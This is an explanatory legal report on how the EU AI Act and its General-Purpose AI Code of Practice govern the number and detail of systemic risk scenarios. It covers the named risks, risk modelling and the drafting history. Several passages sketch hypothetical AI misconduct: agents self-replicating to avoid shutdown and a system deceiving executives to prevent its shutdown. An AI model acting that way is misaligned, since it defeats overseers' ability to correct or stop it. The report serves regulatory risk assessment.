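# Systemic risk scenarios under the EU AI Act: how many, how detailed, and how compliance would be judged

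## The law, the Code of Practice and what a risk scenario is

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Companies that put the most capable of these models on the EU market must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms that the models' advanced capabilities make possible, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or assistance with biological weapons. Most of these companies do so by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

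The duty to write risk scenarios comes from one sentence, Measure 2.2 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter commit to developing "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they identify, and "the number and level of detail" of those scenarios must also be appropriate. The sentence gives no figure or template. A company might write three one-paragraph scenarios about cyberattacks, or eighty of ten pages each, and Measure 2.2 alone would not settle whether either set was enough. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, but this gives little further guidance.

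### Who has to comply

The duty falls on the provider of a model. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, for payment or free of charge. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

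Systemic-risk duties apply to only some of these models. Under Article 51, in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token (word fragment) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion training tokens would therefore take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.4 × 10^12), or about 1.01 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission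 put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros.

A provider can contest the presumption. The European Commission's online text of *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may include arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject those arguments, and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it. The Act's relief for open-source models does not extend to models with systemic risk, even if anyone can download their weights. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not automatically take on all of a provider's obligations.

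The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. As of early December 2026 no such list seems to be public, so outsiders rely on estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold. That count is old. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* already listed over 30 in June 2025 and estimated about two new ones a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would now be above 60. The number of companies is much smaller, "a handful" according to the Commission's Q&A. When the Code came out, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of developers the new rules on general-purpose models would cover. xAI has signed the safety chapter, which suggests that it also sees itself as a provider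 of models with systemic risk.

### The duty in the Act

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they cause harm, or could cause "reasonably foreseeable" harm, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use those products.

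The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" covers harms that have never happened. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An insurer can estimate both for car accidents from past records. There are no records of pandemics that began with an AI model's help, so to estimate the probability of one, a provider has to describe a scenario in which it happens and judge how likely each part of the scenario is.

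The duty is in Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyber threats. Point (b) is the legal basis for scenario work. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.

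The word "scenario" does not appear in Article 55, in the definitions in Article 3, or in Articles 51 to 53, which cover classification and general duties. The Code's drafters chose scenarios as a method for carrying out an obligation that the legislators had stated in general terms.

### The Code and its signatories

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the Code to 13 independent experts, who took input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers and civil society groups. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models. The third,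 Safety and Security, covers scenarios and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind that chapter.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the others are small developers for whom the safety chapter may never matter. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, also reported in late July that Meta had not signed. Not signing does not exempt a provider from Article 55, but it leaves open whether the provider has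 to write scenarios at all, since it never committed to Measure 2.2.

### When the duties apply

Providers have had to meet these obligations since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

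Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Some of these models were at the frontier when the Code appeared. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu about the final safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in scope, and all three were already on sale. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, did not move this date or the other two. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that it mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk AI systems", a separate category that depends on what a system does (such as screening job applicants) and not on how capable the underlying model is.

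### The steps in order

Developing scenarios is an early step in a longer process. A signatory first adopts a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. It then carries out a full risk assessment of each model at least once before placing the model on the market.

The signatory begins the assessment by identifying systemic risks. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model, based on the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65), and picks out the systemic ones. It must also include four risks that the Code specifies for all signatories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then develops scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified.

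Next, the signatory analyses the risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, for instance from incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. It also evaluates the model itself, with benchmarks, red-teaming or experiments on how much the model helps people at a task. It then models the risk by specifying the pathways from the model to the harm. Samwald and colleagues expressly require this modelling to build on the scenarios. Finally, the signatory estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical".

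The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria set out in its Framework. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. The decision must also leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment. If the risk is acceptable, the release can go ahead. Otherwise, before proceeding, the signatory must add mitigations, such as filters on the model's outputs or stronger protection of its weights against theft, and it may also withhold or restrict the model. It then repeats the identification, analysis and decision, including the scenarios. The AI Office normally receives the results in a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market.

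This order is flexible. The parts of the analysis may overlap and repeat, and a signatory can use model evaluations at any stage. A surprising test result could well lead a company to add a scenario it had not thought of. Monitoring continues after release, and a serious incident or a material change in the model's capabilities can trigger a new full assessment.

### Risk, scenario, risk model and evaluation

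The glossary does little to distinguish these steps. It defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which repeats the term, and its definition of risk modelling uses nearly the same words to describe pathways through which a systemic risk might materialise. An invented example makes the differences easier to see.

The risk is cyber offence, which in the Code means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. This is a broad category of possible harm and doesn't specify a particular event.

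In one scenario within that field, five criminals pay for ordinary access to the model. None of them could write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) alone, but with the model's help they find an unknown flaw in remote-access software that hospitals in several EU countries use. Over one weekend they lock the patient records of forty hospitals and demand a ransom. The scenario includes an attacker, a method, a target and a harm, but still no indication of how likely it is.

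A risk model breaks the story into steps and sets out what each step depends on. Suppose that ten such groups try every year, and that a group gives up if it fails at any step. Half get past the AI model's refusals, 20% of those find a flaw, 50% of those turn it into a working exploit, and 40% of those strike before the software maker issues a fix. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Without the AI model there are no refusals to get past, but only 2% of groups find a flaw and only 10% of those can exploit it. If 40% of those still strike before a fix, the expected number is 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.008 a year, or one every 125 years. The difference, 0.192 attacks a year, is the AI model's uplift, meaning the harm it adds to the baseline without it. If each attack does €50 million of damage, the uplift is €9.6 million a year.

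A model evaluation would give evidence for one or two of those numbers. The provider might put the model in a closed test environment with a hundred programs that have known flaws, and count how many flaws it finds and exploits. The score helps estimate the 20% and the 50%, although criminals attacking real software would not do exactly as well as the model does in a test. It doesn't measure how many groups would try or how fast a fix would arrive. The same test could also provide evidence for a quite different scenario, such as a state intelligence service attacking an electricity grid.

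In practice the border between a scenario and a risk model is blurred. With enough added steps and branches, the hospital story becomes the risk model, so how detailed a scenario must be is partly a question of how much modelling a provider has to do in advance. There are also a great many scenarios to consider, because changing the attacker, the target or the way into the network creates another one, and cyber offence is only one of at least four risks.

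## What an "appropriate" number and level of detail means in the text

Each signatory has to decide which of the many possible scenarios to write and in how much detail. The Code governs that decision mainly through the word "appropriate" in Measure 2.2, which calls for "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail", for each identified risk. The Code's glossary defines both "appropriate" and "including", and the definition of "appropriate" relies on those of "best practice" and "state of the art".

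### Measure 2.2 word by word

The glossary requires scenarios to be "suitable and necessary", which depends on their purpose. Measure 2.2 belongs to Commitment 2, under which identifying risks should make two later steps easier: analysing each risk and deciding whether it is acceptable. A set of scenarios is therefore suitable if a company can base those steps on it. If a provider's only cyber scenario were the attack on forty hospitals described earlier, it would help the provider estimate the harm from ransomware gangs, but would be of little use for estimating the harm from an intelligence service that attacks a power grid. The decision on acceptability has to cover cyber offence as a whole.

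"Necessary" can set a minimum, obliging the provider to write every scenario the analysis needs, or a maximum, excusing it from writing any others. The second sense is familiar to EU lawyers, since a measure is necessary in EU law only if no less burdensome one would achieve the same aim. The glossary doesn't specify which sense applies. A sensible reader would probably apply both, so the provider should write roughly as many scenarios as the analysis needs. This is a real standard, but it produces a figure only after somebody has worked out what the analysis needs.

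The Code gives the word "including" a special meaning: the items that follow it are a minimum and indicate others of the same kind. The number and level of detail must therefore always be appropriate, but a set of scenarios can still be inappropriate in other ways. Samwald and colleagues don't name these, but obvious candidates are scenarios that lack variety, are implausible or are out of date. For example, a provider might write thirty ten-page scenarios about biological weapons, all involving a lone graduate student trying to make the same virus. The number and level of detail would be appropriate, but the set would omit terrorist groups, state programmes and laboratory accidents.

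The phrase "for each identified systemic risk" means that the duty applies to each risk separately. Forty scenarios about cyberattacks can't make up for having none about manipulation, so the number of identified risks implies a minimum number of scenarios. The plural "scenarios" is only weak evidence that each risk needs at least two, since English speakers often use a plural for a whole collection without meaning that each member has several, and one of the Code's appendices refers to "the systemic risk scenario" in the singular.

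### The circle in "best practice"

According to the glossary, a process can be appropriate if it follows best practice, follows the state of the art, or goes beyond both with something more innovative. Best practice is what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk at a given time. If providers had settled on, say, a dozen two-page scenarios for each risk, a signatory could follow that custom and cite it as best practice. If no such custom exists, a company cannot rely on its competitors for a standard.

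Agreement among providers would create a different problem, because they would be setting the standard they have to meet. If the handful of providers all wrote one paragraph per risk, each could claim that one paragraph was best practice. That claim could be challenged, because providers must accept the practice as the one that *best* assesses the risk, and a habit they follow because it is cheap doesn't meet that condition. But an outsider would struggle to prove why a company follows a habit. The definition also doesn't say how many providers must accept a practice, or how any of them would learn what the others do. They send their Model Reports to the AI Office, and the summaries they publish need only describe the results at a high level.

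Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a law firm's client briefing, describes the final Code as having less detail on risk assessment and more general principles than earlier versions. The firm suspects that the Commission is hoping for a "market-led consensus" on what providers' frameworks should contain, and finds a lack of clarity in the meantime. Such a consensus would fill the gap in the definition of best practice, but it would also let the companies set the standard.

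The state of the art depends only partly on what providers themselves do. The glossary defines it as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and university researchers and government institutes can advance that forefront independently of companies. However, because the definition is relative to best practice, it is unclear how far a provider has to go where no best practice exists. In a young field, the forefront may also consist of several rival methods that would give different numbers of scenarios.

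"Appropriate" still has meaning despite this circularity. The requirement to be suitable and necessary comes first, and following best practice is only one way to meet it. If a company's scenarios can't support its risk analysis, the company falls short no matter what its competitors do. Measure 10.1 also requires a signatory that relies on a particular best practice, or on a state-of-the-art or more innovative method, to keep a justification for that choice and give it to the AI Office on request. A company that defends its three short scenarios as industry custom therefore has to say what the custom is and why it adopted it.

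### The stricter rule for risk modelling

The wording is stricter at the next stage, where Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for the risk modelling that builds on the scenarios. Samwald and colleagues set the same level for model evaluations in Measure 3.2 and for risk estimates in Measure 3.4. Lawyers usually assume that a difference in wording reflects a difference in meaning, especially between provisions this close together. On that assumption, scenarios don't always have to be state of the art.

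The rule on modelling could still indirectly raise the standard for scenarios, because a modelling method can only be applied to a scenario with enough detail. Suppose the best available method requires a probability for each step of an attack. The scenario "criminals use the model to attack hospitals" has no steps, so someone would first have to decide who the criminals are, how they get into the network and what they do there.

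A provider doesn't have to spell out pathways to harm while writing the scenarios, though, because that is the task of risk modelling. It could write half a page in the first week, add the steps in the fifth, and comply with Measure 3.3.

Having too few scenarios is harder to fix later than having too little detail. A modeller can easily add steps to a short scenario, but may never think to model one that nobody has written down. In the earlier invented example, the AI model's uplift from hospital attacks came to €9.6 million a year. Suppose that the model also leads to an average of one extra attack on the electricity grid every hundred years, and that such an attack would do €2 billion of damage. This adds 0.01 × €2 billion, or €20 million a year, for a total of €29.6 million. A provider that never thought of the grid would report about a third of the total, even if its modelling of the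 hospital attacks was flawless. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for the systemic risk as a whole, so the omission would make the required estimate too low. Together, the rules on modelling and estimation seem to raise the standard for the number of scenarios more than for their detail.

### Where the Code gives figures and checklists

The Code sets precise requirements elsewhere. For each relevant model evaluation, a signatory must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the Office asks. If a provider's model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider has two days to report it after learning of the model's involvement. In one place, the Code even defines "appropriate" with a number, stating that at least 20 business days is an appropriate length of time for most evaluations. A company can depart from this rule of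 thumb with good reason, and the drafters could have written a similar one for scenarios.

The Code's section on protecting models from theft also describes in some detail one type of attacker that providers must guard against. This attacker is roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. A good cyber scenario would need similar detail about its attackers, but the Code provides it only for the security of the model itself. Each provider decides how capable the attackers in its own scenarios are.

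Model evaluations also have to meet general quality standards. Their results must be accurate within the test (internal validity), which a company can support with large enough samples and repeated runs. The results must also be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test (external validity), and other researchers who use the same data, code and conditions must get consistent results (reproducibility). The Code doesn't require comparable checks for scenarios, though they are easy to imagine. For example, a company could give two teams the same information and see whether they independently write similar scenarios.

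Measure 2.2 contrasts most clearly with Measure 8.1, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 defines four responsibilities and provides a checklist. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management. Senior managers of activities such as research or product development manage the risks. Another executive, who must not run those activities, supports and monitors this work. Somebody such as the head of internal audit assures the board that risk management is adequate. Under the Code, a signatory that does all of this, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. The words "as appropriate" leave some uncertainty, but a company can use the checklist to find out roughly where it stands, which it can't do with Measure 2.2.

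The text gives no examples of scenarios, though it does give examples for other measures that rely on "appropriate". It lists eight ways of gathering model-independent information, eleven ways of monitoring a model after release, and eight safety mitigations.

### From the first draft to the final Code

The experts who wrote the Code added the scenario duty late in the drafting. They published three drafts before the final version, starting in November 2024 with the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Its measures on identifying and analysing risks required signatories to identify the pathways by which a model could produce a systemic risk, and the probability of the risk materialising through them, but didn't mention scenarios.

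The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December (European Commission, *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). It now defined a pathway as a series of connected events, conditions or factors that lead to the risk, and it allowed the detail of the analysis to vary with the risk. Scenarios had only minor roles. For example, a company could define its risk tiers in terms of "harmful scenarios", and it had to use relevant scenarios when it designed evaluations.

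The second draft also contained many numerical targets. One was for 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier to be state of the art. Another was for a company to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests as it spent on its largest project unrelated to safety. The draft had no target for scenarios. For evaluations, "state of the art" meant methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best. If the drafters had extended that test to scenarios, researchers would have judged whether scenarios met it. The final glossary gives researchers no such role, and its definition of best practice depends on what providers accept.

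In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced a separate measure on scenarios. Signatories had to develop at least one scenario for each selected risk and take account of reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, whether negligent, reckless or deliberate. Each scenario had to include the pathways from the model to the harm and the sources of the risk, such as dangerous capabilities. The drafters said the measure should help companies understand the risks and better connect risk identification with risk analysis. They suggested risk modelling and threat modelling as methods but required neither.

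Four months later, the drafters had removed most of this. The final Measure 2.2 does not set a minimum of one scenario, require particular contents or suggest methods. Some of the contents reappear elsewhere in the Code. Pathways moved to risk modelling, and a list of possible sources of risk applies to all of Commitment 2, including the scenarios. But the drafters clearly loosened the duty in one respect, because a company could now write a scenario without a pathway and argue that the pathway belongs to the next stage.

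The final wording arguably tightened the requirement on the number of scenarios. Under the European Commission's third draft, a provider could write one scenario for a risk and stop, because the draft asked for "at least one". The final wording gives no number that is always enough. One scenario might be enough for a risk that the model hardly affects, and far too few for a risk that it greatly increases.

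The drafters removed all numerical targets from the third draft, in several cases because the targets were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the number without serving its purpose. This also helps explain why the text doesn't say how many scenarios are required. A required number would be very easy to game, since a company that had to produce twenty scenarios could write one and change only the city to make the other nineteen. However, the drafters' plan in March still stated that "Measures should be specific" and that providers should clearly understand how to meet them, and Measure 2.2 doesn't live up to that principle. This history is not strong evidence of what the final text means, because people may delete a rule either because they think it is wrong or because they think it is too obvious to state.

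### What the recitals add

The final Code opens with recitals, which set out the principles behind it. In EU legislation, recitals help to interpret the binding provisions but can't override them, and the Code's recitals should probably be read similarly.

The first recital matters most for scenarios. Signatories recognise in it that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This brings "appropriate" closer to the stricter wording of Measure 3.3. Under the exception, a provider whose model does very badly on simple biology tests might be able to rule out a biological weapons risk without an elaborate set of scenarios. But it would first have to know which abilities an attacker needs, which requires thinking through at least a few ways an attack could happen.

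Under the recital on proportionality, the degree of scrutiny, and especially the level of detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the risk. This supports a fuller set of scenarios for a more dangerous model, but a provider doesn't know how dangerous its model is until it has done some of the analysis, which builds on the scenarios. The practical solution is to start with a rough estimate, perhaps from similar models, and write more scenarios if the risk turns out to be larger. Under the same recital, providers don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, so they can reuse last year's scenarios if those still fit the new model.

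The recital on precaution favours writing more scenarios. Precaution matters most where poor or missing data prevent a complete assessment, which is the normal situation for catastrophes that have never happened. A provider therefore can't cite a lack of data as a reason to write fewer scenarios. Signatories should also extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. If few people let AI agents manage company networks today but many will within a year, a provider should write a scenario for the coming year. However, precaution doesn't indicate how many scenarios are enough, because people can always imagine one more disaster.

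The recital on smaller companies allows simplified ways of compliance where proportionate and mentions exemptions from some reporting duties. Under Commitment 7, small and medium-sized companies may also put less detail in their Model Reports if they lack the capacity for more. The recital's general wording might extend to scenarios, but the specific concessions are about reporting. A good reason not to stretch them too far is that a small company's model can help an attacker just as much as a large company's.

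In another recital, signatories acknowledge that nobody has yet settled the best methods for making these models safe. If a provider can show that a more efficient method gives equal or better safety outcomes, that method should count as advancing the state of the art. For example, a provider might have an AI system generate thousands of candidate scenarios and ask experts to merge them into fifteen. To show that the fifteen were as good as a hundred written by hand, the provider would need a way to compare sets of scenarios, and the Code doesn't offer one.

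The AI Office could use the recital on interpretation most directly. Under it, signatories agree to read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could therefore publish a rule of thumb for scenarios, like the 20 business days for evaluations, without a change to Measure 2.2.

### One paragraph per risk, or every way it could happen

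The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets another part of the Code in detail. It covers Commitment 8, mostly the checklist in Measure 8.1. It combines three standard legal methods. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation from the surrounding text and related law, and teleological interpretation from the purpose of the rule. The report also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (preferring an interpretation that gives a rule some practical effect). It then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for companies and a more detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

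The same approach would suit Measure 2.2, although there is much less text to interpret. Experience from other industries would be especially useful because it provides a reference outside the circular definition of "best practice". Strictly, the glossary counts only what providers of these AI models accept as best practice. Methods from aviation or nuclear power could still qualify as state of the art if they are part of the forefront of "relevant research, governance, and technology".

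A company that wants to write only one short paragraph for each risk could make a respectable legal case. The ordinary meaning of "appropriate" includes no number, and the drafters removed the required contents they had tried out in March 2025. They wrote "at least state-of-the-art" for risk modelling and for the steps immediately before and after it, but not for scenarios. "Necessary" rules out superfluous work, and any missing detail can be added later, during the modelling. If the company's competitors also write one paragraph per risk, it is following the only existing practice.

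This argument fails because it ignores the purpose and practical effect of Measure 2.2. The paragraph "a terrorist group uses the model to help build a chemical weapon" adds almost nothing to the Code's own description of the chemical and biological risk, which already covers helping malicious actors to develop and use such weapons. If that paragraph were enough, a company could comply by rewording the list of risks, and Measure 2.2 would have no practical effect. The Code also requires evaluators to match the skills of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" in their tests, which they can't do if nobody has described those actors. What competitors do is best practice only if they accept it as the best way of assessing the risk. The company would also remain exposed under the Act itself, because Samwald and colleagues state explicitly that following the Code is not conclusive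 evidence of compliance.

An official at the AI Office could go to the other extreme and demand a scenario for every materially different way a risk could come about, each detailed enough for step-by-step modelling. The official would argue from the purpose of the scenarios, because a provider has to estimate the whole risk and decide whether it is acceptable, and every missing scenario makes the estimate less reliable. The recitals on precaution and the state of the art support this, as does the rule that modelling must build on the scenarios.

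The official has a stronger case than the company but asks for more than the Code requires. The official reads "appropriate" as "at least state-of-the-art" in every case, whereas the recital uses the word "often" and makes an exception for risks that a simpler method can rule out. The official also overlooks that "necessary" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, so a provider shouldn't have to write a scenario that couldn't change its estimate or its decision. Requiring full detail from the start would make companies do the modelling twice, because the drafters moved the pathways out of the scenarios and into the modelling.

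A more basic problem with the demand for every materially different scenario is that the Code contains no test for when two scenarios differ enough to count separately. The Code does use the words "materially different", but there a company is comparing the scenarios for a new model with those for an older one, so it has a reference set. A first set of scenarios has no such reference. For the same model, one official could count ten scenarios and another two hundred.

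## Which risks need scenarios

Measure 2.2 applies to each systemic risk separately, so the total number of scenarios depends first on how many risks a provider identifies. A provider that identifies five risks and writes six scenarios for each has thirty. If it had overlooked one of those risks, it would have twenty-four scenarios, none of which would cover that risk.

Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to include four risks that the Code names, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a mandatory floor. Each signatory must also search for other systemic risks that could stem from its model. This search leaves much more room for argument than the four named risks do, particularly over harms to fundamental rights such as discrimination.

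### The four risks that always count

Samwald and colleagues define chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as the risk that a model enables CBRN attacks or accidents. A model can do this by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people, for instance by teaching someone without laboratory training to grow a virus. It can also significantly increase the harm that capable people could do, for instance by helping trained virologists make a virus more contagious. The definition covers every stage from designing a weapon to acquiring, releasing and using it.

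Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks and includes the same two kinds of help. The Code's examples are automatically finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, carrying out operations and scaling up attacks. A model that ran a million tailored intrusions at once would probably qualify, while a chatbot that helped one criminal polish a phishing email would not.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It can happen without a human attacker. For example, AI agents that maintain a company's servers might copy themselves to outside machines before the engineers can switch them off. The Code links the risk to deception, self-replication, power-seeking, misalignment with human intent or values, and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own.

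Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The emphasis is on long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, and the definition also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. The third draft included large-scale fraud, but the final definition doesn't mention it, so it is less clear whether a scenario about mass investment scams belongs here.

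A provider can't drop any of these four risks just because its model seems harmless in that respect. The tests for whether a risk is systemic apply only to the other risks. Even a model that is very poor at chemistry and biology therefore needs CBRN scenarios, although a short set might well be appropriate.

### The search for other risks

Signatories start with a list of candidate risks, drawn from the Act's five types of harm: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on about a dozen examples in the Code, including major accidents, failures of critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health or the environment, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. They must also consider incidents and near misses involving their own or similar models, and any relevant information from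 the AI Office or its scientific panel. If the Office warned providers about a new risk, each would have to consider it, but not necessarily accept that it was systemic.

Suppose that employers across the EU use a model to screen job applications, and that the model tends to rank people with foreign names lower. Discrimination is one of the Code's examples, so the provider has to consider it as a possible systemic risk. The provider then analyses the nature of the risk, including three essential characteristics taken from Article 3(65): whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, whether it has a significant impact on the EU market, and whether it can spread at scale. The hiring case easily meets the third condition, because hundreds of recruitment companies could build their software on the same model, but it is much less clear whether it meets the first two.

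The Code adds six "contributing" characteristics, which inform the decision without being conditions. Applying them to the hiring case and to a pandemic that somebody starts with a model's help gives rather different results:

| Contributing characteristic | Pandemic | Biased hiring |
|---|---|---|
| The risk grows with the model's capabilities | Yes, since better advice helps more people succeed | Disputed |
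| The risk grows with the model's reach | Somewhat, though one user could be enough | Yes, since more employers means more rejected applicants |
| Harm can come quickly | Yes, within weeks | No, it builds up over many hiring rounds |
| Harm can set off other risks or chain reactions | Yes, for example if hospitals and supply chains fail | Possibly, through long-term unemployment |
| Harm is hard or impossible to reverse | Yes | Partly, since software is easier to replace than lost careers |
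| A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Yes | Arguably, since one decision in training could affect every employer |

The Code doesn't specify how many of the six a risk should have or how to weigh them. The six fit sudden catastrophes better than harms that accumulate through many small decisions. A provider that only counted the clear cases would probably keep the pandemic and drop the biased hiring, even if the bias affected millions of people.

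The provider also looks at the sources of the risk. Samwald and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of 37. Fourteen are capabilities, such as finding ways around human oversight, planning over long periods, using software tools or automating AI research. Ten are propensities, or behavioral tendencies, such as discriminatory bias, making up information or colluding with other AI models. The other thirteen concern a model's properties and surroundings, such as how many people use it, how easily someone can remove its safeguards and how well defenders can keep up with attackers. In the hiring case, the relevant sources would be discriminatory bias, the number of users and perhaps a lack of human oversight.

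Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that the named risks and their sources make systemic risk concrete enough to design specialised tests for it. A general reasoning test might not reveal that a model can help make a dangerous pathogen, but a test designed by biologists for that purpose could. Vanschoren, an outside expert, worked from the third draft. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

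Vanschoren also warns that high capability isn't the same as high risk. A model that scores below the frontier on general tests may still have dangerous tendencies, which a provider that looked only at benchmark scores could miss. The study is less helpful for deciding how many scenarios are needed, because it loosely uses "scenarios" to mean the four named risks themselves. If Measure 2.2 used the word that way, a provider could write its scenarios by copying the four definitions.

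### Four scenarios, eight or more

A provider that identifies only the four named risks needs 4 scenarios if one per risk is enough, or 8 if the plural in Measure 2.2 means at least two per risk. Adding discrimination as a fifth risk raises these totals to 5 and 10, and adding privacy as a sixth raises them to 6 and 12.

The number of scenarios would probably vary between risks. A provider might write twelve for cyber offence, ten for CBRN, six for loss of control and five for manipulation, or 33 in all. If it also treated discrimination as a systemic risk, it might write four more, bringing the total to 37, and it would have to carry out the full risk analysis for discrimination. This extra work gives providers a reason to conclude that a borderline risk isn't systemic.

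The number of scenarios also depends on how a provider divides up risks. The Code treats CBRN as a single risk, but a provider that split it into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would have seven risks in all and need at least seven scenarios, without knowing anything more about its model. A provider might also merge discrimination and privacy into one "fundamental rights" risk and write half as many scenarios for them.

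One scenario can also illustrate two risks. If an AI system deceives the executives who are about to shut it down, that is both loss of control and manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers. If hackers use a model to sabotage a chemical plant and release toxic gas, that could be both cyber offence and a chemical attack. Two scenarios could illustrate all four named risks, and Measure 2.2 does not expressly forbid using one scenario for two risks. But the provider would have to estimate the whole CBRN risk from a single attack on a chemical plant, and it would learn almost nothing about pandemics from that.

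The law does not automatically accept any of these figures as enough, because the scenarios still have to suit the analysis that follows. A provider with eight scenarios could fall short if both of its CBRN scenarios were about nerve gas, or if all eight were excellent but its search had missed a fifth systemic risk.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The drafters argued for months with legislators, civil society groups and some companies about which risks should be compulsory. The first draft, from November 2024, had six categories, which were large-scale discrimination, cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, persuasion and manipulation, and the automated use of AI in research.

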